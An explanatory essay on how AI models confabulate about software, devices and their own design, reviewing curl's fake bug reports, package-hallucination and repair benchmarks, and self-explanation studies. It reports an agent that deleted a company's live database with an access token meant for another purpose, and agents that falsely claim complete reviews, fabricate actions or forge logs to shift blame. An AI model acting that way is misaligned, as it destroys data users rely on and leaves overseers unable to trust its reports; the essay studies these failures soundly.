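curl is a free program and code library for transferring data over the internet. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, estimates that it runs in up to 30 billion installations. The project used to pay from $500 to $10,000 for reports of security flaws. One report from May 2025, *HTTP/3 Stream Dependency Cycle Exploit* (2025), submitted under the name evilginx, described an attack that would let a malicious server corrupt curl's memory. HTTP/3 is a version of the protocol that carries web pages, and a stream is one of several parallel exchanges on a connection. In the supposed attack, the server declares that stream 3 depends on stream 7 and that stream 7 depends on stream 3, and curl crashes while processing the loop.

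The function that supposedly crashed does not exist in curl, and the report's debugger session was fake, according to Brockmeier (2026), in *Open source security in spite of AI*, an account of a talk by Stenberg. Stenberg's verdict, in his slides, was "Nothing in this report is real". The report also included code for the server, commands to launch the attack and advice on defence, and its details agreed with one another. The server code sent long runs of the letter A, and the debugger output showed a processor register filled with 41s, the hexadecimal code for A, as if the server's data had overwritten curl's memory.

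The fake report combined a real protocol feature with a common type of memory error and the usual layout of a security report, but it reflected no knowledge of curl's own code. The feature, stream dependencies, is a rarely used part of HTTP/2, the previous version of the protocol, and curl supports it. In June 2026 the curl project disclosed a real memory flaw in that code, in *HTTP/2 stream-dependency tree UAF* (2026). That flaw has a different trigger: a program that uses curl must set up the dependencies itself, then reset and close the transfer.

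Stenberg recognizes AI-written reports by their style, such as excessive politeness and perfect English. He can't tell from style which model wrote a report or what its user asked for. Someone hoping for a reward may have asked for a frightening exploit, in which case the request, as well as the model, is partly responsible for the invention. Stenberg believes that many senders think they are helping.

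Stenberg writes in *Death by a thousand slops* (2025) that each report occupied three or four members of a seven-person team for 30 minutes to three hours each, or 1.5 to 12 hours in total. About 20% of the reports in the first half of 2025 were recognizably "AI slop", and only about 5% described genuine vulnerabilities. Some of the rest were equally poor, but the team could not immediately tell whether AI had written them. Brockmeier writes that a form asking reporters to declare their use of AI worked for three or four reports, and then people stopped admitting to it. The project closed its reward programme at the end of January 2026.

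In April, Stenberg wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that slop was no longer a problem. Almost every report now involved AI, and reports were arriving about twice as often as in 2025. But 15–16% described confirmed vulnerabilities, a share at least as high as before AI. Maintainers of other projects, including Firefox, Python and the Linux kernel, told him they saw the same trend.

AI tools still make mistakes about curl, but most of the errors in two later cases concern how serious a problem in real code is, whereas the 2025 report described code that did not exist. In May 2026 Stenberg described an analysis by Anthropic's model Mythos that listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours of checking, the curl team accepted one. Of the other four, three were shortcomings that curl's documentation already describes and one was an ordinary bug. *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026) covers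 another AI scanner, which produced 45 findings. The team classed five as vulnerabilities and 36 as ordinary bugs. Three were not bugs, and one had the problem backwards, so its proposed fix would have introduced the vulnerability it reported.

When a reader asked what caused the improvement, Stenberg, posting as bagder, replied, "we changed nothing, the tooling changed". Ending the rewards may also have helped, although Stenberg had found little sign of that in early February. But better tooling doesn't mean the underlying models confabulate less. A tool that can read curl's source code doesn't have to guess which functions exist, and a reporter who tries to reproduce a crash can discard it if it turns out to be false. The same model might still invent functions if it had to answer questions about curl from memory.

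### A guess that an agent acted on

An agent, a model that can carry out actions as well as write text, can act on a false assumption before anyone reads it. In April 2026 Jer Crane, who runs the car-rental software company PocketOS, gave a routine task to Claude Opus 4.6, working in Cursor. According to freeCodeCamp's (2026) summary of Crane's account, the agent was working in a staging environment, where developers test changes away from the live system, when it encountered a credential mismatch. It decided to fix this by deleting and recreating a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted the data. It found an access token created for another purpose and sent the command. The whole sequence took nine seconds and deleted the live database and its backups.

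Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* quotes the agent's reply when Crane asked for an explanation. The agent said it had "guessed" that the deletion would affect only staging. It had not read Railway's documentation or checked whether the two environments shared the volume. The assumption was natural, since staging environments are meant to keep tests away from live data.

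Railway also applied its 48-hour recovery window only to deletions made through the website's dashboard. Deletion by API, the interface through which programs send commands, was immediate and permanent, as the API documentation stated. This difference would surprise many users, and a Railway employee had explained it to another customer earlier that month in the support thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026).

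PocketOS had to start rebuilding its data by hand, but Railway recovered it within days. Tom's Hardware reports that Railway changed the API so that a program can no longer bypass the recovery window. The guess was only one cause of the loss. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* reports that Crane blamed the surrounding systems more than the model, because a single call could erase a volume and its backups without confirmation.

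The agent may not even have guessed. It wrote its explanation when the conversation already showed what had gone wrong, and chatbots also make false claims about their own abilities, so it may have given a typical reason for such a mistake instead of the actual one. In Railway's post about agents, Abdelwahab suggests that an agent often doesn't understand the difference between production and staging, or "has a model of it that's wrong". Only a wrong model would involve a confabulated mechanism.

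### What cases can establish

These cases show that false claims about products can come from a general chatbot or a company's own support desk, or can reach a maintainer through a third person, and that an agent may act on one without stating it first. The harms included unplanned development work, lost customers, wasted expert time and, if the agent's explanation is right, deleted data. The people harmed may never have consulted the model. Holovaty and Stenberg both had to deal with claims that other people had obtained.

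Cases cannot show how often this happens. The number that become public depends on four quantities:

> public cases = answers given × share confabulated × share noticed × share of those made public

Outsiders can count the public cases, but they rarely know any of the quantities on the right-hand side. If people ask three times as many questions while the share of confabulated answers halves, the number of public cases rises by 50% even though the models have improved. For the same reason, a fall in public cases would not show that newer models confabulate less. The PocketOS incident suggests that a leading model of early 2026 could still make this kind of mistake, but it does not show how often that happened or whether later models do the same.

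curl comes closest to providing a rate, because Stenberg knows how many reports the project received. But people chose which reports to send, so the figures describe submissions rather than model answers. Tests that measure how often models invent functions and packages avoid this problem by recording every answer.

### Why plausible errors go unreported

A false claim is likely to go unnoticed until someone acts on it and visibly fails. ChatGPT's advice led people to upload files that Soundslice's scanner couldn't read, and Soundslice logged the failures. If ChatGPT had instead misdescribed how the scanner recognizes notes, users would have behaved the same and the logs would have contained nothing unusual. Likewise, most users of Larkvault, the invented backup program, would never have a reason to check its block size.

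A plausible explanation can also stop people looking for the real one. Customers who believed Cursor's one-device rule had no reason to report a bug. They complained because they disliked the rule. A dull or convenient false explanation might have gone unnoticed.

Checking a claim about a product often takes inside knowledge. Anyone can search curl's code for a function because the code is public. With a closed product, usually only the maker can check the claim, and the maker may prefer not to publicize the error. A freeCodeCamp article describes a support bot that told a paying customer that a new feature did not exist. The bot made this error because nobody had added the feature to its database. When the customer objected, the bot replied that the company was "ripping you off". The article withholds identifying details because the case comes from a friend's company.

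Public statements by Amazon and Meta about incidents involving inaccurate AI advice do not include the advice itself, so outsiders cannot tell whether it described a mechanism that did not exist. In March 2026 Amazon acknowledged that one of several recent incidents on its shopping site involved an engineer who had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool "inferred from an outdated internal wiki". Amazon said the cause was unrelated to AI and blamed its systems for letting a user error spread. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that an internal document had originally named AI-assisted changes as a factor in a pattern of incidents, and that the reference disappeared before the meeting to discuss them. At Meta, an agent's inaccurate technical advice led to almost two hours of unauthorized access to company and user data, according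 to a report by The Verge in the AI Incident Database.

Unsupported claims that happen to be true are even harder to find. If Soundslice had already accepted tablature, ChatGPT could have made the same recommendation with just as little evidence, and Holovaty would have found nothing unusual in the error logs.

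## Tests on software, devices and engineered systems

Software is the easiest subject for experiments on how often models invent details, because a computer can check whether a library or function exists. Most programs rely on libraries, collections of ready-made code that programmers download from public registries.

Suppose a user asks for a script that starts a backup in Larkvault, the invented backup program. The model might import a library called `larkvault`, call its function `start_backup` and set the parameter (a named setting the function accepts) `compress=True`, even if none of these exists. Miranda-Pena, Reeson and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of Static Analysis Methods*, count invented libraries, functions and parameters as library hallucinations, along with giving a function the wrong type of data.

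Some coding errors, such as a missing bracket, have nothing to do with gaps in knowledge. Gao, Fan and colleagues (2025) write in *A Systematic Literature Review of Code Hallucinations in LLMs* that ordinary errors and hallucinations are hard to tell apart because both produce wrong output, though only hallucinations are confident output without a foundation. They expect models to hallucinate more with private code, which they have rarely seen in training. Nearly all the tests below use public code.

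### Packages that do not exist

*The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) is the largest recent measurement. Five models each answered about 40,000 programming questions, half about Python and half about JavaScript. Churilov extracted the names of the packages (downloadable libraries) that the models' code installed or imported and looked them up in the two languages' live registries. A name counted as invented only if two separate methods failed to find it in two rounds of checks at least 12 hours apart. A name still counted as invented if somebody registered it after the model produced it.

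Between 3.63% (Claude Haiku 4.5) and 5.02% (GPT-5.4-mini) of package mentions referred to invented packages. Between 2.15% and 3.39% of answers contained at least one invented name. GPT-5.4-mini had the highest rate by mentions but the lowest by answers, mainly because it gave no usable code for 31.51% of the questions.

The questions came from an earlier study by Spracklen and colleagues, who tested 16 models from 2023 and 2024. Commercial models invented 5.2% of the packages they mentioned, and open-source models invented 21.7%. The best model's rate was 3.59%, so the best result has hardly changed in two years. However, DeepSeek V3.2, the only open model in the newer test, did about as well as the commercial ones. The newer test covers models released up to March 2026, and several are smaller versions of their makers' models, so its rates may not hold for the strongest models of late 2026.

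All five models invented the same 104 names, as one would expect if models build names from common naming habits. But models could have learned some of the names missing from the registries from their training text, rather than invented them, because at least 23 of the names the models suggested had belonged to packages that the registries removed for containing malware.

Name checks can also count correct code as an error. Some packages have one name for installing and another for importing. For example, programmers install scikit-image but import it as `skimage`. An earlier version of Churilov's study listed 127 names as invented by all five models, but 26 of them were correct import names of this kind.

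*Names Can Hurt* (2026) studied coding models that run on a user's own computer. Its checker flagged 179 of 823 package names. About half of those flagged did not exist. The rest existed but had registry entries that looked suspicious, such as a package registered as `skimage` that is not the real scikit-image. Checking only whether the name existed would have missed it. However, the checker also wrongly flagged `taskgraph`, a name that belongs to a Mozilla project, because of its registry entry.

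These mistakes matter for security because an attacker can register an invented package name and wait for people to install the package. Churilov found that this is still uncommon. Within six months, people had registered about 1% of the invented names, and one of those packages contained malware.

Only a minority of the errors that models make with fast-changing libraries are outright inventions. For *Understanding and Mitigating Library-Related Issues in LLM-Generated Code*, Majdoub, Hamid and colleagues (2026) had models write 100 programs with LangChain, AutoGen and similar tools for building AI applications, then checked the import statements by hand. They found 228 errors in 84 of the programs. In 93 cases the component was real but the path to it was wrong, often because the library's developers had moved it. Only 28 errors involved invented components. One program imported `OpenAIGym`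 from OpenAI's library, which has no such component. OpenAI Gym was a real but separate toolkit, so the model seems to have attached a familiar name to the wrong product. An outdated path is more like a recalled claim that is no longer true. Both errors crash the program, so a test that only counts crashes would not distinguish them.

### Functions that changed after training

To study what a model does when it lacks information, researchers need to know what information it lacks. In *When LLMs Lag Behind*, Ashik, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models on 270 changes to eight Python libraries. The changes all appeared after December 2023, later than any of the models' training data. They included 97 new functions, 128 modifications, and 45 functions that the developers had withdrawn or were phasing out in favour of an alternative. Each model had to write a short program demonstrating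 each change. In one condition it received only a brief description of the change, and in the other it also received the function's documentation.

A judge model, a language model that grades other models' output, checked whether each program used the change at all. It agreed with human reviewers on 91.4% of a sample of 1,000. Ashik and colleagues then ran the programs that passed.

| Result | Description only | With documentation |
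|---|---|---|
| Programs that used the change at least in part | 74.64% | 92.87% |
| Of those, programs that ran | 42.55% | 66.36% |
| Programs that used the change and ran, out of all programs | about 34% | about 58% |

The first two rows are averages over models and types of change, while the last pools the counts for each model.

The new functions come closest to the Larkvault case. A model with only the description knows that the function exists and what it is for, much as a model that has read two reviews knows what Larkvault does, but it has to work out the details itself. Among programs that used the new function, about 38% ran when the model had only the description, compared with about 64% when it had documentation. Functions in the same library tend to follow the same conventions, so inference from similar functions probably helped, although the descriptions may also have revealed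 some details.

When Ashik and colleagues gave the models documentation and also asked them to reason before writing code and then check it, the share of programs that ran rose to about 74%. In one of the remaining failures, GPT-4o mini had to demonstrate `unique_values`, a new function in the NumPy library, but it called the older function `unique` and used "unique_values" as a variable name. Of the 19 programs that failed to use a newly added function at all, about 12 used an invented one instead.

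Another failure involved `cubature`, a function in the SciPy library that estimates integrals using a rule the user can choose. GPT-4o mini chose `genz-malek`, which SciPy does not have. The model may have misspelled `genz-malik`, a real SciPy rule, rather than made up a name. It also had the documentation in its prompt, so this is not a clear case of filling a gap in knowledge.

Of the programs that used the change, 781 failed to run. Just under half of these failed for unrelated reasons, such as syntax errors. Another 26.6% had wrong parameters, and 16%, or about 125 programs, failed because of what Ashik and colleagues call "hallucinated behavior". These programs call the right function but rely on something it doesn't do, for example by treating its result as a different type of data. This category is the closest in these coding studies to a confabulated mechanism, because the function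 is real but the assumption about how it works is false. The judge model sorted the failures into categories, and its choices matched human labels in 45 of 50 cases.

All 11 models are old by late 2026 standards, and the strongest was GPT-4o mini. The benefit of documentation is more likely to hold for newer models than the exact percentages are. Majdoub and colleagues found a similar benefit with newer models, including GPT-5. Their system retrieved current documentation and tested the code before returning it, which reduced library errors by 38.1% to 54.6%, depending on the model.

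### What static analysis can catch

Running a program reveals only the errors it reaches, and unknown code can be dangerous to run. Static analysis examines code without running it. Miranda-Pena and colleagues tested two common tools for Python, Mypy and Pyright, and their own checker, which compares each call with the library's documentation. Six models, mostly older or small, wrote the code for three sets of programming tasks. For the three small models, between 5.4% and 22.2% of programs failed with the kind of error that invented features cause.

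The static tools flagged between 14% and 85% of these library hallucinations, depending on the model and tasks. The higher figures are misleading because a tool can flag a faulty program without identifying its actual fault. Miranda-Pena and colleagues inspected 600 failures by hand, 200 from each set of tasks. On DS-1000, a set of data-science problems, Mypy and Pyright together flagged 56.7% of the sample but identified the actual fault in 37.6%. On another set, ODEX, they flagged 19.0% and identified the fault in 4.0%.

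The researchers also estimated how many of the 600 failures any static method could plausibly catch, with results from 48.5% to 77% depending on the set of tasks. Python makes static detection difficult because the type of data can change while a program runs. One program gave NumPy's function `random.choice` a list of pairs. Both the function and the parameter exist, but the function accepts only a one-dimensional list. The tools missed the mistake because the information they had didn't specify the list's shape.

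Unclear tasks caused some apparent hallucinations. In two of the three sets of tasks, more than a third of the inspected failures arose because the task did not make clear what data the program would receive or should return. A model that made different assumptions from the test's designers then appeared to have invented something.

Miranda-Pena and colleagues also tried to stop models from inventing calls as they wrote code, by blocking any token that would produce a call missing from the documentation. This restricts a model to real names but does not teach it what they do. When asked for a horizontal stem plot, a type of chart, a model without the block used a parameter that did not exist. With the block, every parameter was valid, but the program still did not produce the required chart.

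### Advice on repairing devices

Researchers have to compare a model's explanation of a phone or laptop with that of someone who knows the device, because a wrong explanation does not produce an error message. In *Evaluating LLMs' Effectiveness on Real-World Consumer Device Repair Questions*, Rahman, Hasan and colleagues (2026) collected 991 questions from Reddit, of which 350 were about data recovery, 335 about phones and 306 about computers. Three technicians, each with more than ten years' experience, wrote reference answers, and three others checked them. Six models then answered every question in English and in Bangla.

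A judge model, GPT-5.4 mini, rated each answer from 1 to 5 for correctness, completeness and practicality, and marked it as safe (1) or unsafe (0). Its prompt included the technician's answer only for the correctness rating. Rahman and colleagues averaged the four ratings into an overall score between 0 and 1. The highest score was 0.84, for GPT-5.4 on data recovery in English.

Phones were the hardest subject. The table gives average scores for phone questions in English, calculated from the scores Rahman and colleagues report for each type of fault.

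| Model | Correctness (1–5) | Completeness (1–5) | Share of answers judged safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 3.29 | 4.38 | 75% |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 2.95 | 3.36 | 57% |
| Qwen 3.6 | 2.95 | 3.74 | 22% |
| Claude 4.6 | 2.69 | 3.87 | 18% |
| Gemini 3.1 | 2.64 | 3.47 | 13% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2.33 | 2.84 | 47% |

Every model scored higher on completeness than on correctness, though the two scales are not strictly comparable. The judge had no technician's answer to compare with when it rated completeness, so it was in much the same position as an ordinary reader. It often rated an answer as covering what was needed, even though the answer scored only moderately against the technician's.

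Rahman and colleagues read the low-scoring answers and found that many gave generic troubleshooting where the question called for a diagnosis of the particular device. One question asked how to diagnose a Face ID failure on an iPhone 12 mini after the battery had been replaced and the sensor assembly refitted. Models often gave incomplete or general advice on such questions. The researchers note that these repairs depend on Apple's own calibration tools and documentation, much of which is not public. The models' training data therefore probably contains little about them, and Smith and colleagues' tests with scholarly references suggest that models fabricate more on rarely covered topics. Even GPT-5.4, the strongest model, did not distinguish well enough between kinds of storage device and treated different computer faults as the same.

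One would expect this of models that fill gaps with what is typical, but the study does not establish that they confabulated, because it graded correctness without separating confabulation from other failings. Advice to check a cable is generic but not false, and a model could give it to avoid guessing at details it lacks. A correctness score of 3 means an answer is partly accurate but misses important points, so the scale combines omissions with false statements. The prompt also asked for a single concise paragraph, which left little room for detail.

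The grading also has weaknesses. Technicians wrote the reference answers but did not grade the models, and the judge comes from the same company as the highest-scoring model. The prompt required each model to state its confidence in its answer, but none of the four ratings uses that figure, so the scores do not show whether models were less confident when their answers were generic.

### The wiring of power networks

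*PS-HalluBench* (Chowdhury, Rahman and Li, 2026) came closer to separating missing knowledge from poor reasoning. It has 200 questions about electrical power systems, in five groups of 40. Ten models answered from memory, without tools, and two of the researchers graded all 2,000 answers without knowing which model had written them. They agreed on 97.85% of the answers and settled the rest by discussion. Overall, 39.35% of the answers were correct, and GPT-5.4 did best, with 73.5%.

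The most relevant group of questions concerns which parts of a network connect to which. Thirty of them are about standard research test networks, and a model without documents has to recall how the parts connect. GPT-5.4 answered 19 of these 30 correctly (63.3%), and 29 (96.7%) when Chowdhury and colleagues asked again with verified data on the connections. The other ten questions supplied the connections from the start, and GPT-5.4 answered nine of them correctly the first time.

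The comparison shows that GPT-5.4 could reason about a network once it had the data, so most of its errors on the standard networks came from missing or faulty knowledge. It still gave wrong answers about networks whose layout it couldn't recall, which is close to confabulating about a specific system. However, the score doesn't distinguish between connections the model invented based on typical layouts and connections it misremembered. The test was also small, with one model answering 30 questions once in each condition.

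Another group of 40 questions tested whether models notice that they lack information. For 21 of them, the correct response was that the data did not allow an answer. One of these asked which way power flows along a line between two points at slightly different voltages. In an alternating-current line, this depends on the timing of the voltages as well as their size, and the question gave only the size. Across the ten models, 41.43% of responses to the unanswerable questions were correct, compared with 77.89% for the answerable ones. The prompts did not tell the models that they could decline to answer. GPT-5.4 answered 87.5% of the 40 questions correctly, so the weaker models account for much of the failure.

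### Experts reading answers about their own papers

The studies described so far mostly grade a final answer or a piece of code. Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026), in *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*, asked scientists to read whole explanations and say what was wrong with them. They tested Mixtral, an older open model, and gave it passages from the scientists' own papers with each question. In the first phase, two experts reviewed 68 answers, and the team drew up a list of error types from their comments. The final list has 20 types, including omissions, misread questions and several sorts of hallucination.

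One question concerned BVI (blade-vortex interaction) noise, the sound a helicopter makes when a rotor blade passes through the swirling air left by another blade. The system expanded BVI as "Boundary Value Problem", a term from mathematics. It then explained the noise in terms of monopole sound sources, but blade-vortex noise involves dipole sources. Martin-Boyle and colleagues note that the explanation was internally consistent and might convince a non-expert. The system seems to have filled in the meaning of the letters from general knowledge, although its instructions were to rely only on the papers.

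In the second phase, ten other scientists each wrote 12 questions about their own papers. One asked what a diffractive optic is. The system answered that it changes light through "reflection, refraction, absorption, and diffusion". The expert objected that such a device works by diffraction, as its name indicates. The answer listed things that optical components in general do to light and missed the mechanism that sets this device apart.

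Experts catch only some errors like these. Each of the ten scientists first commented freely on the answers, then reviewed them again using a checklist of error types. In the free comments, no more than three scientists mentioned any specific type of hallucination. Only one reported invented details in citations at first, but eight did when using the checklist. The scientists were reading about their own work, so other readers would probably miss more.

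### Testing for invented mechanisms

None of these studies directly measures how often models invent mechanisms. Code tests detect a false idea of how a function works only when the code depends on that idea, as in the "hallucinated behavior" failures. Suppose a model writes a program that sorts a list correctly, and adds that the function it used works by repeatedly splitting the list in half. If the function works another way, the explanation is a confabulated mechanism. The program still runs, every name in it exists, and static analysis finds nothing wrong, because these checks don't cover the explanation.

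An expert can read the explanation and reject it, but this takes far longer than checking by machine, as Churilov could do for nearly 200,000 answers. The ten scientists in Martin-Boyle and colleagues' second phase each spent two hours on 12 answers, or about ten minutes per answer. At that pace, 200,000 answers would take more than 33,000 hours. Judge models are faster, but the one in the repair study needed answers written by technicians, 991 in all, to assess correctness.

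An expert's verdict also doesn't show how the model arrived at a claim. In the Larkvault example, the model inferred both the claim about encryption and the one about hashes, but an expert would accept the first and reject the second. To count unsupported claims as well as false ones, researchers would have to know what the model had learned about the product.

A direct test could combine two existing methods. Ashik and colleagues chose changes that the models could not have seen in training, and Chowdhury and colleagues asked the same questions with and without the facts. The test could use products whose makers changed an internal mechanism to something unusual after a model's training ended. The model would explain the mechanism once from memory and once with the documentation, and experts would grade each claim separately. If the explanation from memory presented the typical mechanism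 for such products as fact, and the one with documentation did not, the error would be hard to attribute to poor reasoning. Asking the model how the mechanism worked before the change would help to separate invention from outdated recall.

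## Models explaining their own design and abilities

Users also ask language models how the models work, what they can do and how they reached an answer. A model may know less about itself than one might expect, because its parametric knowledge comes from its training text, most of which predates the model. That text describes earlier models and AI systems in general. Later training can add a few facts, such as the model's name and maker.

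Makers of commercial models publish little about the models' architecture, meaning how a network's parts are arranged. *Another Blueprint in the Wall* (Khadangi, 2026) describes an answer in which xAI's Grok 4.6 distinguished public information about Grok 1, an earlier model, from the unpublished details of later ones.

A model can search the web or run code only if the application around it provides those tools. The model learns which tools it has mainly from instructions that the application adds to the conversation. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (O'Brien, Santos Alves and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of GPT-4. In 2023 OpenAI gave it a tool for running Python code, at first only for paying subscribers who switched it on, so "I can run Python" was true only for some GPT-4 users. If the application's instructions don't mention tools, the model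 can only infer its abilities from what AI assistants usually do.

*Breaking the Illusion of Identity in LLM Tooling* (2026) points out that the training text about language models includes both critical analyses and promotional material, and that the style of a question affects which of the two an answer resembles. On this view, the same process produces both accurate self-descriptions and confident confabulations.

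### Blueprints on request

Khadangi held 60 sessions, ten with each of six models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google. In each session, Khadangi asked the model what architecture it would prefer and what limited its present one, then asked for technical details, and finally asked for a complete diagram in text characters. Khadangi also described an imagined audience and pressed the model to be open, but gave it no new evidence about how its makers had built it.

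Some answers were still very specific. GPT-6 Astra stated that it could not inspect its complete implementation, then described a network with 128 working memory slots, six encoder blocks and at most 32 rounds of computation, with equations for deciding when to stop. Claude Opus 5 initially expressed doubt that it could examine itself, but one of its answers went on to itemize a budget of about 10.6 billion parameters. Usually, only one or two of each model's ten sessions reached this level of detail.

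Khadangi calls the result "blueprint confabulation". The term covers equations, dimensions, wiring diagrams and program outlines that look like an internal specification but have no connection to the real system.

Many of the answers opened with a strong caveat and continued with pages of exact detail. A caveat about the whole answer doesn't show which components come from published research and which numbers are arbitrary, and it is lost when somebody copies only the diagram. Khadangi suspects that readers remember the specification better than the caveat, but did not test this on readers. In some answers, Gemini introduced a design as one it would prefer, and later in the conversation used wording that could be read as a description of its current architecture.

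The designs also resembled one another. Most had a persistent internal workspace, several kinds of memory, specialist modules, a checking step and a variable amount of computation. Nearly every component appears in published research, so models trained on the same papers could assemble similar designs without revealing anything real. In all ten sessions, for example, each of the two Claude models proposed reading raw bytes instead of tokens, as the published Byte Latent Transformer does. The coding models that Churilov tested likewise invented some of the same package names as one another.

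These sessions are weak evidence that models make false claims about their own architecture. The prompts invited imagined designs, and a design presented as imagined is not a confabulation. Some details did sound like descriptions of the current model, but outsiders cannot check them because they do not know the true architectures. Khadangi coded the answers qualitatively and reports no frequencies, so it is unclear how many answers "many" refers to. The framing also affected the answers, as the designs varied much more without the imagined audience. The sessions do show that asking a model for more detail can be enough to produce it, even after the model has accurately said that it does not know.

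### Invented output and claimed actions

Claims about what a model has just done are easier to check than claims about its architecture. O'Brien and colleagues used WildChat, a public collection of conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. The assistant in these conversations ran on GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 and could not access the web, run code or remember earlier sessions. The researchers used language models to help screen 11,429 conversations involving Python, then read the 754 that remained after screening and cleaning. In 450 of those, a user appeared to assume the assistant had an ability it lacked.

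Sometimes the assistant went along with the assumption. One user listed eleven numbers and asked which of them added up to 389. The assistant wrote a program, followed by a block of "output" containing two solutions. Both add up to 389, but one includes a 6 and the other a 14, neither of which was on the user's list. Another user asked for a reminder to call someone in two days. The assistant replied that it had set one for 2pm, a time the user hadn't mentioned. In other conversations it claimed to have reviewed a file on the code-sharing site GitHub, or to have tested code on a website.

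These replies have the same structure as the template-filled explanations that Marín collected. Tutorials often show a program's output after its code, and reminders have times, so the assistant supplied an output and a time. A model may correctly predict what a short beginner's program would print because it has seen many similar exercises, but its claim to have run the code is still false.

A search for phrases such as "I cannot" found explicit refusals in only 30.7% of the 450 conversations. The share was 62.9% where the user wanted an image or other non-text output, but 25.3% where the request needed internet access. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that this is because an assistant limited to text can make up a summary of a web page but not a picture. Part of the difference may come from their labelling rules, which left out many conversations where a user asked for a plot and accepted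 a program instead. They did not count the fabrications.

Models can also confabulate when they refuse requests. When one user asked for help collecting data from a website, the assistant declined, saying this was unethical and against OpenAI's policies, but did not mention that it had no internet access.

In April 2025 the research group Transluce reported similar behavior in a more capable model, a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3, which claimed to have run code when it had no tool for doing so. In a passage that O'Brien and colleagues quote, Transluce wrote that o3 "frequently fabricates actions it took to fulfill user requests" and defends the fabrications at length when users challenge them. The released version of o3 had tools for running Python and browsing the web, so a claim to have run code could be true in ChatGPT even though it was false in the set-up that Transluce tested.

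The problem persists in models with tools. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked agents based on 12 current models to review collections of files, then compared the agents' reports with records of the files they had opened. The study covered five tasks and 1,140 runs. The researchers leniently counted a file as covered if the agent had seen a single line unique to it, but agents still missed at least one file in 67.9% of runs. In 52.8% of these incomplete runs, the agent claimed a complete review, and in another 27.5% it did not disclose the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had covered every file.

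These false reports differ from o3's because the agent normally had a record of which files it had opened in the text it was working from, so there was no gap in its knowledge to fill. An exception is an agent that delegates part of the work to another agent and passes on that agent's report without checking it. Smyth and colleagues cite research suggesting that reinforcement learning can favour apparent completion over honesty, which is consistent with the argument that training rewards guessing. If that is the cause, giving an agent more information about its own actions will not be enough to make its reports accurate.

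Incident reports describe similar behaviour. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026) counts 86 incidents in which coding assistants claimed to have taken actions, with no evidence that they had, and 53 in which they forged evidence such as terminal logs. In one of these, an agent that had caused a crash produced a false history of code changes that shifted the blame. Like other collections of cases, these counts don't show how often such behaviour occurs.

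### The schoolbook explanation of a sum

For a few simple tasks, researchers can compare a model's explanation of its own working with evidence from inside the model. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, did this with Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024. They asked it for 36 + 59, and it correctly answered 95. They then traced which internal features (patterns of activity that stand for recognizable concepts) had contributed to the answer, and found two paths working in parallel:

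1. One path estimated the size of the sum. Features for "something near 36" and "something near 60" led to one for "the sum is near 92".
2. The other path worked out the last digit. Features for numbers ending in 6 and 9 led to one for "the sum ends in 5", as if the model had looked it up in a table.
3. The two results combined to give 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9 to get 15, carrying the 1, and then adding the tens. The trace shows nothing like carrying. The explanation is partly right about the last digit, since the model did combine the 6 and the 9, but the model apparently did not follow the sequence of steps it described.

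The last-digit feature for 6 + 9 is also active when the model works out a journal's publication year from its volume number. Lindsey and colleagues tested the feature's causal effect by replacing it with the one for 9 + 9, and the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998, matching the last digit of 9 + 9. Other models also seem to add by methods that aren't taught in school. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark found that three mid-sized models represent numbers as points on a helix, and proposed that the models add by manipulating these points. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* reports circular representations of numbers in Llama 3.1 8B.

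The tracing method gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts that Lindsey and colleagues tried. Even then, it captured only a small part of the computation, so Claude could have done some carrying in the part the method missed. The same caution applies to a second example in Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025). Claude sometimes claimed to have done a calculation when asked for the cosine of a large number, but the researchers found no trace of one.

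Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to how the model learned each skill. It learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, which people wrote about their own methods. It learned to add because training adjusted its weights until the answers came out right. No text described the resulting method, so Claude 3.5 Haiku gave the usual description of addition. The Larkvault example is different because the model could have learned from Larkvault's documentation how the program detects changes.

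A user would have had no reason to doubt the explanation, because the answer was correct and the schoolbook method does produce it. An accurate label for the explanation's source would have been "inferred from how people usually add".

A single sum is too little evidence to conclude that models have no usable information about themselves. The same research traced a circuit that responds to whether a name is familiar. Khadangi describes the wider research on introspection as mixed, with some studies finding that models can predict their own behaviour to a limited extent.

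### Self-descriptions that fit any model

It is hard to tell from a model's description of itself whether the description is specific to that model. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested this through predictions, using 12 models (counting versions with and without reasoning separately) and nine sets of behavioural tests. One set measured how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects, for each of many exam subjects. The researchers asked each model to predict such rates for itself, then for capable AI agents in general. They scored both kinds of prediction by their correlation with the model's measured behaviour, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no relationship.

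| Information given to the model | Question about itself | Question about AI agents in general |
|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | +0.04 | +0.16 |
| The exact test questions | +0.24 | +0.28 |

Models had no advantage in predicting their own behaviour. When given the exact questions, other models' answers about themselves predicted the tested model's behaviour better than its own answers did, with an average correlation of +0.35. A record of the model's past behaviour helped somewhat, but a different model that read the same record made better predictions (+0.28 against +0.19). The largest models were not detectably better at describing themselves than the smaller ones.

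The result means little where models all behave alike, because an answer about models in general is right about each one. It is more informative on two sets of tests of whether agents follow a policy, where most of the measurable variation was specific to the model. On these tests, questions about the model itself did better than questions about agents in general, but the correlations were only +0.11 and +0.22. Other models' answers about themselves did about as well.

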